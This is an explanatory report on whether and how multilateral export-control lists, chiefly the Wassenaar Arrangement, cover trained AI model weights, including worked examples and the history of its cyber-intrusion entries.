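# Model weights in multilateral and allied export controls

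## What are model weights, and how does an export control reach them?

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical information may leave a country. They cover weapons and also dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses, such as machine tools, lasers and some computer chips. Many countries that export advanced technology control roughly the same items because they negotiate their control lists together. Those lists developed mostly around physical products and the know-how for making them. A trained AI model fits awkwardly among these items because the part a buyer or thief would want, the model weights, is a file of numbers.

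### What the weights are worth

A large language model is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers choose the form of the formula, called the architecture, and then train the model. During training, a computer runs the formula on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The weights are the resulting numbers, which US rules also call parameters. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes them as essentially the "knowledge" of the model. The code that runs a model is small compared with the weights, and a person with both and enough computing power has a working model.

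A copy of the weights is therefore worth nearly as much as the project that produced them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, gave cost figures in a study of how developers might protect their weights. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. At that rate, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief also needs the architecture, but RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights, and an attacker might infer it from the weights anyway. Prices have changed since 2023, but newer figures would hardly close so wide a gap.

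Copying a model's weights does not give someone the skill to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats that skill as a separate asset, held in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads, though it notes that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. The weights themselves are a discrete digital object that a developer can keep on a few guarded servers. This is convenient for export control because a regulation can describe the file and a company can log who opens it.

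All of this concerns closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights file private. Developers of open-weight models publish it for anyone to download. RAND observes that guarding particular copies then has no value, and export controls generally exempt what is already in the public domain.

### Why governments care

The most obvious worry is theft. While a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. None of these safeguards apply to someone running a stolen copy, and nobody can recall the copy. By early 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites a language model from Meta and another from the French company Mistral. A licence requirement will not stop thieves, who will ignore it. It binds the company that holds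 the weights, so it affects sales, foreign data centres and joint ventures more than theft.

Military use is a concern even when weights are transferred openly. SIPRI reports that armed forces and arms manufacturers increasingly look to civilian software and data for their own systems, and many AI models are designed to serve many purposes. Governments also want to keep any lead they have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the spread of algorithmic know-how could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. A weights file contains less of that know-how, but whoever receives it gets a finished model without having to train one.

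### How weights leave a country

The weights of a frontier model, one at or near the front of the field, can take up terabytes of storage. Someone could carry that much through an airport on a few ordinary disk drives, which would be a physical export of the kind customs officers look for. It is easier to send the weights over a network, where a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second.

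An intangible transfer is an export in which the exporter sends software or technology abroad electronically, or gives somebody there access to it, without shipping anything. Model weights can be transferred this way when a foreign customer downloads them from a server in the developer's country, when the developer uploads them to a data centre abroad (perhaps one it rents to serve customers there), or when an engineer in a foreign office logs in and opens the file. For more than two decades, European rules have covered software and technology sent by electronic media, fax or telephone. Ordinary use of a chatbot from another country does not transfer the weights, because they stay on the server and only questions and answers travel.

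Some states, including the United States and Japan, treat the release of controlled technology to certain people inside the country as an export, even though nothing crosses a border, because those people may pass it to a foreign state or take it home. This is called a deemed export. If weights are controlled, a developer may need a licence before a foreign employee at its headquarters can open the file. Japan clarified its rule in May 2022 to address technology leaks through people, according to *中間報告* (2024), an interim report by a committee advising the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

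Authorities see very little of such transfers. Brockmann writes that enforcement has to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics, and that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. Mistakes are also harder to correct than with physical goods. If a government learns that a buyer has used imported machines for military purposes, it can tighten control over later shipments. The METI report points out that technology keeps spreading once it has been transferred. Model weights are an extreme case because anyone who has the file can copy it perfectly.

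### From a regime's list to a licence

No international body licenses exports. The common lists come from four informal groups of states, or regimes, each concerned with a class of weapon.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of meetings in London in 1975. India had exploded a nuclear device the year before, showing that technology supplied for peaceful purposes could be used to make nuclear explosives. The group now has 48 participating governments. The Australia Group deals with chemical and biological weapons. According to its *About us* page, it first met in 1985, after United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons and had bought some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Forty-two countries and the European Union take part. Seven industrial powers founded the Missile Technology Control Regime, or MTCR, in 1987. Its 35 members concentrate on rockets and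 drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies. Of the multilateral export control regimes, it matters most for AI because its dual-use list is the one with broad categories for electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security. It replaced COCOM, the Coordinating Committee through which the United States and its allies had kept strategic goods from the communist bloc. COCOM's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to wind it up, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Negotiators agreed on its successor in December 1995 in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague. Thirty-three founding states, including Russia, adopted the basic document in July 1996, and the new lists applied from that November. According to its *About Us* page, the arrangement now has 42 participants and is not directed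 against any state or group of states.

The end of COCOM also changed who decides whether to allow an export. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* describes a move to "national discretion", under which no country could veto another's exports. Under Wassenaar, which kept that principle, members agree on the list by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

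The list binds exporters only once a state has written it into its own statutes or regulations. METI's committee calls Wassenaar a gentlemen's agreement with no legal force, and the other regimes have no legal force either. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's own history, which the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), says that the group's guidelines are not legally binding and that governments apply them through national legislation.

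In the European Union that step takes a while, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* shows. The regimes made their decisions during 2024. The European Commission adopted a new EU list on 8 September 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. The list was published on 14 November and entered into force the next day. The Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) opens by stating that it implements the controls of the four regimes and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The list applies directly in every member state, but exporters still apply to their own country's authorities for a licence.

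Britain has its own, similar legislation. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) prints a code letter beneath entries that come from a regime, W for Wassenaar or M for the missile regime, so that exporters can trace their origin. The list is only a guide, and the orders and regulations it copies from are the binding law.

National discretion leaves a gap in Wassenaar's controls. In the nuclear, missile and chemical regimes, if one member has refused an export, another must consult it before approving the same export. METI's committee points out that Wassenaar has no such rule, only a system for reporting refusals. If Japan refused an application to export listed software, another Wassenaar state with similar software could still supply the same customer.

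### How to read a list entry

Each entry in the EU and UK dual-use lists has a five-character number, and readers can learn much about an entry from its number alone. The breakdown of 4E001 below uses a key to the EU numbering published by AEB, a trade-compliance software vendor.

| Part of the number | Meaning in 4E001 | Other possible values |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Category: computers | 0 nuclear; 1 special materials; 2 materials processing; 3 electronics; 5 telecommunications and information security; 6 sensors and lasers; 7 navigation and avionics; 8 marine; 9 aerospace and propulsion |
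| E | Type of item: technology | A equipment and components; B test, inspection and production equipment; C materials; D software |
| 001 | Origin: Wassenaar Arrangement (001–099) | 101–199 missile regime; 201–299 Nuclear Suppliers Group; 301–399 Australia Group; 401–499 Chemical Weapons Convention |

So 4E001 concerns technology for computers and comes from Wassenaar. AEB's key marks numbers 501 to 899 as reserved, but the EU and Britain now use the 500s for items that allies control although no regime has formally listed them. American numbers look the same, but the digit after the letter gives the reason for control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US dual-use list, uses 0 for national security, 1 for missile technology, 2 for nuclear non-proliferation, and 3 for chemical and biological weapons. 4E091, the entry the United States created for model weights in January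 2025, follows this pattern.

The text under each entry number determines whether an item needs a licence, usually by setting measurable parameters such as speed, purity or range. Experts adjust these from year to year. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports changes to the entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and the removal of certain temperature sensors that no longer have military significance. Entries under D and E mostly depend on the hardware entries in the same category. For example, 4E001 covers technology for the computers and software listed elsewhere in category 4, but not other computer know-how. Model weights could in principle count as software (D) or technology (E), each of which has its own legal test.

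### Controls on items that no list mentions

A list control applies to an item because of what it is, while a catch-all control applies to unlisted items because of their end use or recipient. The missile regime has required its members to have catch-all controls since 2003, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group added them to its guidelines in 2004. According to Brockmann, the usual triggers are use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that deliver them, and military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Catch-all controls can cover a very wide range of items. Japan's, for example, cover everything except food, timber and similar goods.

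Sometimes an exporter needs a licence because of what it knows about the end use. A government can also notify a company that a particular transaction needs a licence. Japan, the United States, the EU, Britain and South Korea all have this power, according to METI's comparison of national systems.

Catch-all controls therefore already apply to model weights. A developer that knows its customer wants a model for a nerve-agent programme needs a licence even if no control list covers the model. But developers will rarely have such definite knowledge, because a general-purpose model has no single end use at the time of transfer, and a recipient that starts with customer service can move on to intelligence analysis without seeking anyone's permission. METI's committee saw this as a weakness in technology controls generally, since a deal that is wholly civilian when signed may acquire a military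 use years later. If a control list included model weights, an exporter could tell whether a model is controlled by comparing it with the listed parameters, without having to guess the customer's plans.

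## Does the Wassenaar list cover a trained model today?

No entry on the Wassenaar list names model weights, and none covers an ordinary general-purpose language model. The list does cover some specialised models. For example, a neural network trained to pick out submarines for a military sonar needs an export licence for much the same reason as the rest of the sonar's software. For models between these two cases, the answer depends on a few definitions that negotiators wrote with ordinary programs and engineering documents in mind.

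All of these definitions appear in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), dated 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Members have updated the list since then, but there is little sign that they have changed the parts relevant to AI models. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), which covers the EU's adoption of Wassenaar's December 2024 edition, records no amendments to the General Notes. The UK government's *NTE 2025/13 The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) lists editorial amendments to several military entries, including the one on software, and some deleted or replaced definitions. The EU added the regimes' 2025 decisions to its list in September 2026. The additions included chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times'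 *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

### The tests for software and technology

Most software and technology is on the list only because of its connection to another listed item, so exporters have to judge how close that connection is.

Wassenaar defines software as one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program as a "sequence of instructions" that a computer can execute directly or after conversion. The typical software entry covers programs "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. Terms in quotation marks in the list have the meaning given in its definitions, while all other words normally have their dictionary meaning. "Specially designed" has no general definition, so national authorities have to decide for themselves how special a design must be. Brockmann, in an analysis for SIPRI, notes that some are stricter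 than others. His example of software that meets the test is a program that enables a listed item to perform a specific function or reach a specific technical parameter.

The list defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". It can be technical data, such as drawings and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. Almost everything an engineer knows would meet that definition for some product, so the General Technology Note at the front of the list limits the controls to technology "required" for a listed item. "Required" technology is only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". For example, the list covers digital computers above 70 weighted teraflops, a measure of speed that the list defines. A design for linking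 processors that pushes a machine past that speed is required technology, but the drawings for the machine's cabinet are not, even though the manufacturer also needs them.

Required technology stays controlled even when someone wants it for an unlisted product. An exporter therefore cannot avoid the control by citing a second, harmless use. This matters for trained models because many of them have such a use.

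The two classes also have different exemptions.

| | Software | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Usual link to a listed item | "Specially designed or modified" for it | "Required" for it |
| Already in the public domain | Exempt | Exempt |
| On general sale | Exempt if buyers can install it without substantial help, except for information-security software | No exemption |
| Basic scientific research | No exemption | Exempt |
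| Patent applications | No exemption | The minimum necessary information is exempt |
| Installing, running or repairing an item | The minimum necessary object code is exempt if the item's export has been authorised, except for information-security software | The minimum necessary information is generally exempt if the item is unlisted or its export has been authorised |

The public-domain exemption matters most for AI. It covers software or technology that has been made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright does not count as a restriction. The retail exemption does little for closed-weight developers, who sell access to their models without releasing the weights. The exemption for basic scientific research covers work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. A university group studying why neural networks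 learn could rely on it, but a company training a model to sell could hardly do so.

### Are weights software, technology or neither?

The argument for calling weights software is that a customer would receive them in a package with code, and together they turn inputs into outputs on a computer. The code is useless without the weights, and some file formats bundle the two together. The argument against is that a program is a sequence of instructions, and a weights file contains the numbers those instructions multiply and add, but no instructions. Wassenaar makes a similar distinction in its definition of "user-accessible programmability", which requires that a device's user can insert or change programs and excludes "entry of parameters". But that definition concerns setting a device's controls, so it is weak evidence about how to classify billions of trained parameters.

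Technology looks more promising at first. Technical data can take forms such as blueprints, diagrams, models, formulae and tables, and Brockmann thinks this could conceivably include algorithms, training data and fully trained models. The word "models" proves little by itself, because it comes between diagrams and formulae in a sentence that also mentions tape and read-only memories. It evidently refers to the physical and mathematical models that engineers used long before large language models existed. But the argument doesn't need that word, because Wassenaar's members have agreed that lists introduced by "such as" only give examples, and a weights file is literally a set of tables of numbers. It also doesn't matter that a computer produced the numbers. Just Security, an American journal of law and national security, makes this point about the US definitions, which depend on what the information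 is needed for, not on who or what created it.

The rest of the definition is harder for weights to meet, because the information must be necessary for developing, producing or using some product. If the product is the model itself, the weights look more like a part of it than like information about it, just as a car's engine is part of the car and only the workshop manual is technology. The UK government's military list refers to information needed for "goods or software", so one could argue that weights are information needed to use the model's code, but the code would then have to be a listed item, and ordinary code for running a model is not. The case for treating weights as technology is much stronger when the product is something other than the model, such as a sonar or a turbine that the weights help design or operate.

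A third possibility is that weights are neither software nor technology, only data. The list has no general entry for data, and when members wanted to control a collection of data, they wrote an entry for it. The Munitions List, Wassenaar's separate list of military items, includes "libraries", which are collections of technical information that equipment can consult to perform better. This suggests the drafters did not assume that the software and technology entries already covered such collections.

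The control lists do not strictly separate software from technology. A process design kit is a software tool that keeps a chip design within a manufacturer's rules, yet the Wassenaar list addresses it in a note to a technology entry, 3.E.1 (numbered 3E001 in the EU and British lists). The British definition of technology also gives algorithms and source code as examples.

A package that someone can install and run is software on any ordinary reading. Weights on their own fit technology better, provided they serve some other product. The United States also classed weights as technology when it created an entry for them, 4E091, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes. This is limited support, because American officials were writing a new entry rather than interpreting an old one. They never enforced it, and the Bureau of Industry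 and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule behind it in November 2026. Among American lawyers, it remains open whether weights in military systems are "technical data" under the separate US arms rules, according to JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026).

For most models the label makes no difference to the result, because both routes usually start from a listed item.

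### The entries that sound closest

Two entries on the Wassenaar list use terms associated with AI, but neither covers a trained model. Entry 4.A.4 covers "neural computers", which a technical note describes as devices distinguished by their "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" between their components. These machines adjust the connections in their own circuitry as they take in data. A language model runs on conventional processors and its weights are values in memory, so neither the model nor the computer it usually runs on matches the description. The other entry, in Category 3, covers neural-network integrated circuits, which are chips.

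The software and technology entries attached to this hardware might still cover weights. The software entry, 4.D.1, covers software for developing or producing a neural computer, and a network that only runs on one does neither. The technology entry, 4.E.1, is closer because it also covers use. But weights loaded onto a neural computer fail the "required" test because they do not give it the hardware capability that puts it on the list. Likewise, a large model may need a listed supercomputer to run on, but it adds nothing to that machine's speed. A model trained specifically to design such machines would have a much closer connection to them, and 4.D.1 could well cover it.

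Category 4 also has entries on intrusion software, which raise separate questions about models that can write exploits.

The Munitions List could cover more AI. Its software entry, ML21, covers software specially designed or modified to develop, produce, operate or maintain listed military equipment. ML21 also lists some software by function, including software for determining the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Unlike several neighbouring items, this one does not require the software to be specially designed for military use. A network trained to predict how a nerve agent spreads through a city might therefore be covered even if a civil defence agency had commissioned it.

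Another part, ML21.c, covers software that enables unlisted equipment to perform the military functions of listed equipment. An image-recognition network that lets a commercial drone find and attack targets by itself seems to fit this description well. The technology entry, ML22, uses the "required" test and also covers operation and maintenance.

None of this covers a general model merely because soldiers use it. If an army buys a commercial language model to summarise reports, nobody has specially designed anything for military use. The answer is less clear if the supplier retrains the model for a command post. ML21's clause on command and control software uses "specially designed" without "or modified", so a supplier could argue that a retrained civilian model falls outside it. But ML11 also covers automated command and control systems as equipment, so ML21's broader clause on software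 "specially designed or modified" for operating listed equipment could still apply.

### Three models, step by step

An exporter first looks for an entry that describes the model. If there is none, the exporter looks for a listed item that the model serves, checks whether the model's connection to that item is enough for the controls to apply, and then checks the exemptions.

Suppose the developer of a closed general-purpose language model wants to send its weights to a data centre abroad. No entry on the list describes such a model, so the developer has to consider whether it counts as software or technology for a listed item, such as a radar. To count as software, the model would have to be specially designed or modified for the radar. It can help an engineer write radar code, but it was not made for that purpose. To count as technology, the weights would have to be peculiarly responsible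 for the radar's controlled performance, which is hard to argue for a model trained on text about nearly everything. The developer does not need an exemption because the list does not cover the model. Only a catch-all control could require a licence.

There is a serious objection to this conclusion. Technology remains controlled even when it also has harmless uses, so a model's wide range of uses does not by itself exempt its weights. If a model can produce detailed, unpublished instructions for making a listed item, its weights arguably contain required technology. The objection is strongest where a developer has trained its model on a defence company's confidential files. It is much weaker for a model trained mainly on public text, since information in the public domain is exempt. A model's outputs are a separate matter from its weights. Just Security argues that under existing US law these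 outputs can themselves be controlled technology, even if the model is not on the list.

The model may also come onto the list later, through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. It changes the weights, which is a modification in any ordinary sense. If a radar manufacturer fine-tunes the model to operate a listed radar, the new weights may be "modified" for that radar although the original weights were not.

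If the developer publishes the same weights for anyone to download, the model remains off the list. Even if an entry did describe it, the public-domain exemption would release it. In January 2025, American officials also exempted open-weight models, but did so by writing an exclusion into their new control. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that they also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

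Some limits of Wassenaar's exemption are unclear. Many developers attach conditions to their open weights, such as forbidding certain uses. A ban on military use restricts what people may do with the file, not whether they may pass it on. A developer that releases weights only to approved applicants and forbids them to share the file probably falls outside the exemption. The definition also refers to software or technology that someone "has" made available, so a plan to publish next month does not exempt a transfer today. A private fine-tuned version of an open model does not become public just because the original is.

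The third model is a network that a company trains on its own sonar recordings to tell submarines from background noise, for use in a military hydrophone system. The first step succeeds here because ML9 lists underwater detection devices specially designed for military use. The network and its code are software specially designed for operating such a device, which ML21 covers. No exemption applies, because the company has not published the network, does not sell it at retail and has a practical aim. The company therefore needs a licence.

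The dispute over software and technology matters if the company later sends its customer an update that contains only new weights. An exporter who thinks that weights are not a program would say that ML21 no longer applies. But the new weights enable the sonar to recognise submarines, so there is a good case that they are technology required for its operation under ML22. The entry on libraries, ML17.f, might also apply. Its definition easily covers a catalogue of ships' acoustic signatures, and a trained network does a similar job, although it stores no records that anyone could look up. It would be odd if the company could avoid a licence by leaving out the code, and the three overlapping entries make that unlikely.

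For sonar that is not specially designed for military use, coverage depends on the dual-use entries in category 6, which are more selective. They cover, for example, certain software for processing data from towed hydrophone arrays in real time and software that automatically detects and classifies divers using listed sonar. A network that counts fish with similar equipment could fall outside them.

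These examples are the easy cases at either end of the range. Brockmann finds that how the multilateral standards apply to algorithms, training data and models is open to interpretation, and that many states are unsure how to apply them nationally. He does not name those states or cite licensing decisions, so this is an expert's assessment rather than a survey. It fits the text, which leaves "specially designed" undefined and explains technical data by example.

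Brockmann also suggests that exporters approach the harder cases by looking for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development. Basic learning algorithms reveal little because they have so many applications, and in most cases they would fail the "required" test even if the finished model were controlled. Training data can reveal more about what its makers wanted, because somebody has to choose, label and arrange it, often with the finished model's intended capabilities in mind. Many arms producers prepare their own data or commission a proprietary set, which makes it easier to show that a model is specially designed for a weapon. This is why the sonar network is a fairly simple case.

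The method works less well for models that military users buy off the shelf. A general vision model may end up in a targeting system even if nothing in its training data indicates that purpose. Brockmann accepts that export controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. He recommends that states publish guidance on how they interpret the two tests, and suggests new list entries for specific sensitive AI technologies.

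### Missile, nuclear, chemical and biological lists

The other three regimes also control software and technology through their connection with listed items. They can therefore cover a model specialised for one of those items, in the same way that Wassenaar can cover the sonar network. In the EU and UK lists, the General Technology Note that applies to Wassenaar's entries also applies to most of these.

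The Missile Technology Control Regime has an entry for software specially designed for modelling, simulating or integrating the design of rockets and other missile systems, and some AI models fit it fairly well. Engineers can train a neural network to approximate a slow physics simulation, and a network built to predict the heating of a particular missile in flight would fit this description. A general airflow model that is also useful for cars and wind turbines would not be specially designed for missiles.

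The test for nuclear items is somewhat different. Category 0 of the EU list, which covers them, has its own Nuclear Technology Note. In a 2018 edition of the *List of Dual-Use Items*, the note covers technology "directly associated" with any goods listed in that category. On its face, this is a looser connection than "peculiarly responsible". If an operator trained a model on data from an enrichment plant to keep its centrifuges running smoothly, the model would be directly associated with listed equipment, and nobody would need to show that it alone achieves a particular performance level. A language model trained on physics textbooks has no such connection with any particular equipment.

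The Australia Group's lists are the relevant ones for biological design tools, which are models that propose new proteins or genetic sequences with desired properties. The lists cover dangerous pathogens and toxins, equipment for producing them, and related technology. If a laboratory trained a model on unpublished experiments to help it produce a listed toxin in larger quantities, the weights would be information for producing a listed item, and they could be peculiarly responsible for the result. A general protein-design model would probably fail that test for the same reason as the general-purpose language model, because it can be applied to an enormous number of harmless proteins as well as to the toxin.

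The "required" test is hard to apply here because it was written for items with measurable performance. The list covers computers above a certain speed, but it usually names viruses without giving any characteristics, so it is hard to say which information is "peculiarly responsible" for achieving a virus's controlled characteristics. Openly published tools would be exempt in any case. Academic developers might also claim the exemption for basic research, though a tool for designing a particular kind of molecule has a fairly specific practical aim.

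A model that helps make a pathogen more dangerous could come under Wassenaar as well. Wassenaar's definition of biological agents includes pathogens modified to cause casualties, for instance by altering their virulence or resistance to ultraviolet light. The Munitions List covers such agents, and ML21 covers software specially designed for developing listed materials.

Members of the Australia Group have begun to discuss AI. At their June 2026 meeting in Paris, they noted its benefits and risks and discussed effective controls on intangible transfers of technology, according to the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026). They also updated their common control lists, but the statement does not mention any new entry for AI models.

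## Do the cyber-intrusion entries reach a model that writes exploits?

Wassenaar's dual-use list has three entries on hacking tools, and a general-purpose AI model that can write exploits probably falls outside all of them. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. The entries cover software for the "generation" of certain exploits, which seems to describe such a model, but only if someone specially designed or modified the software for that purpose. A model its developer has tuned for attacks is much more likely to need a licence.

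The history of these entries also matters for anyone who wants to add model weights to the list. Wassenaar's members agreed on the entries in 2013 and took until 2017 to correct them, and the United States did not apply them until 2022.

### What members agreed in 2013

After the Arab Spring uprisings of the early 2010s, Western companies were found to have sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. Lawfare names Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team among the sellers. According to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), Britain and France then negotiated two additions to the list. One was equipment for monitoring internet traffic across a whole city or country, which caused little controversy. The other was tools for breaking into individual computers and phones.

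The second addition depends on a definition of "intrusion software", which has two parts. Someone must have specially designed or modified the software to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or alter data, or divert a program from its normal path so that it carries out instructions from outside. The entries then cover what surrounds this software. In their present wording, they are:

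| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4A005 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified for the generation, command and control, or delivery of intrusion software |
| 4D004 | Software specially designed or modified for the same three purposes |
| 4E001.c | Technology for the development of intrusion software |

A neighbouring paragraph, 4E001.a, covers technology for the systems and software in the first two rows.

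None of the entries covers intrusion software itself. A British official explained this in the Wassenaar Arrangement's slides *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017) by saying that each piece of intrusion software is different, and that if the list covered it, anyone who took an infected laptop abroad might be breaking the law. The slides' examples of controlled items are malware toolkits for police forces and commercial penetration-testing software, which companies use to test their own defences. Malware samples, reports to companies that pay for news of flaws in their products, and open-source penetration-testing software are not controlled.

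### How long the repair took

The EU has had the entries on its list since 2015, according to Hinck. The United States ran into trouble at the drafting stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a proposed rule published on 20 May 2015, would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. Almost the only exceptions were for exports to or on behalf of the US government. Officials would normally have refused a licence for any product that could exploit "zero-day" flaws, which are still unknown to the maker of the targeted software. The draft also treated a company's private research into flaws and exploits as controlled technology.

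The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments. According to its *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters said that the entries were broader than intended, that they would burden legitimate business with licences, and that the technology control could cripple security research. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a licence to explain it to that company, or to a foreign colleague in the same office.

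Some of this was the fault of the American draft. Hinck notes that it withdrew an existing exemption for commercially available software and offered no exception for security research. But the critics also blamed Wassenaar's own text. Symantec and FireEye, two security companies, said that the definition included legitimate products that alter a system's code to protect it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *Now Can We Please Just Stop Trying to Ban Software?* that the definitions were too vague for any country to apply without discouraging research. The negotiators do not seem to have wanted this. Experts involved in the talks had told Just Security that they meant to curb trade in systems for spreading intrusion software, not the exploits that researchers use. The text did leave exploits out, but it included the technology for developing them, which researchers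 exchange all the time.

In March 2016, US Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States would try to have the entries removed. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States update* adds that the government also promised not to implement them as they stood. That December, the other 40 members rejected most of what the American delegation wanted but agreed to one change of wording. The original entries had covered tools for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, and defensive products also communicate with malware, for instance to study it. Members replaced "operation" and "communication with" with "command and control". In Federal Times' *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools* (2016), Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had joined the delegation as an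 industry expert, explained that the change was meant to apply the entries to the code attackers use to direct their malware, and not to ordinary defensive tools. Congressman Jim Langevin, who had campaigned for a revision, called the change needed but insufficient in his *Langevin Statement on Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Session*, because the technology control remained as it was.

The members dealt with that problem a year later. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017), dated 7 December, records new notes to the software and technology entries. The technology controls no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them, or to "cyber incident response", which means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. Another note exempts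 ordinary software updates that a system's owner has authorised. (Hinck and BIS both date the "command and control" wording to this meeting as well, but the British official's slides already contained it in July 2017.)

The United States took almost four more years to write its own rule, which it published on 21 October 2021. The rule was due to take effect in January 2022, but BIS postponed it to 7 March, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim rule for new cybersecurity export controls delayed to March* (2022). KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022) reports that a final version followed in May.

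Members needed three years to correct one phrase and four to exempt the everyday work of security researchers. More than eight years passed between the original agreement and its application in the United States. The faulty wording stayed on the common list for the first four, and members that had already adopted it had to work with it. This was a fairly favourable case, because a powerful member wanted the change, industry had explained in detail what was wrong, and the corrections came to a few lines of text. An entry for model weights with a badly chosen threshold could easily take four years to repair, which is about the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT.

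### A general model that can write exploits

Suppose a developer wants to send a foreign data centre the weights and code of a general-purpose model that can find flaws in software and write working exploits for them. *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance to exporters, states that the entries do not cover exploits, even unpublished ones. The model's status under the entries depends on whether it is a tool for generating intrusion software.

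The entries do not cover a model that only finds flaws, because the guidance excludes vulnerability scanners, which look for weaknesses without exploiting them. Not every exploit counts as intrusion software either, since a short script that crashes an unprotected program may not evade or defeat anything. But a working exploit for a well-defended system usually has to get past its protections, so a model that can write one can generate intrusion software in the ordinary sense of the words. The British official's slides describe an attacker who "generates" malicious code offline and then delivers it, which fits a model writing code on request. Members kept "generation" when they narrowed the entries in 2016.

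Only the words "specially designed or modified" then keep the general model out of 4D004. Text editors and compilers also help people produce exploits, but nobody thinks they need a licence for that reason. A developer that trained its model on a broad mixture of text and code, for many kinds of work, can make the same argument. The BIS guidance supports this argument by describing the controlled penetration-testing tools as those specially designed or modified to launch exploits or other malware.

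The argument gets weaker the more the developer has trained the model on security work. Training modifies the weights, so a licensing authority could say that a developer that rewarded its model for breaking into test systems had modified it for generating intrusion software. The developer could answer that it wanted a better programmer, or a better defender. It is hard to tell from the model's behaviour which purpose the developer had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris describes a test in which researchers asked several Anthropic models to fix code containing known or planted flaws, then used several manual steps to turn the answers into scripts for testing the repairs. She argues that nobody can remove this ability without making a model worse at defence. Moussouris is campaigning against controls on these models, but if she is right, capability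 alone is weak evidence of what a model was designed for.

The technology entry, 4E001.c, poses more risk to the developer because it does not mention special design. It covers technology for developing intrusion software, even if that technology has other uses. It may also lack the "required" test, which protects general models elsewhere on the list. Most technology entries, including 4E001.a, refer to the General Technology Note, which contains that test. The 2015 US draft included the word "required" in 4E001.c, but the 2021 rule has neither the word nor a reference to the note. Intrusion software is not itself a listed item, so an authority could argue that the test does not apply and that the weights need only meet the basic definition of technology, which is specific information necessary for development.

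This entry probably doesn't cover a general model either, though that is less certain than for 4D004. The model's weights contain something about nearly every subject, so they are hardly "specific", and people wrote exploits for decades without them, which suggests they aren't "necessary". If "necessary" only meant "useful", the entry would cover any unpublished manual on how an operating system works.

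If a foreign user asks the model for an exploit and an explanation of how to develop others like it, the exploit is not controlled, but the explanation could be technology under 4E001.c. BIS's guidance applies the entry to unpublished specialised information about exploits, but the guidance dates from 2022 and deals with people sharing what they know. A Just Security article about AI outputs in general found that the American agencies had yet to issue authoritative guidance on them.

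### A model tuned for offensive work

Suppose a company trains the same model further on private collections of exploits until it reliably gets past common defences, then offers it to foreign police and intelligence agencies. The company has modified the model for generating intrusion software, so 4D004 covers it on any natural reading. Calling the model a penetration-testing product would not exempt it, because such products are among the standard examples of what the entry covers.

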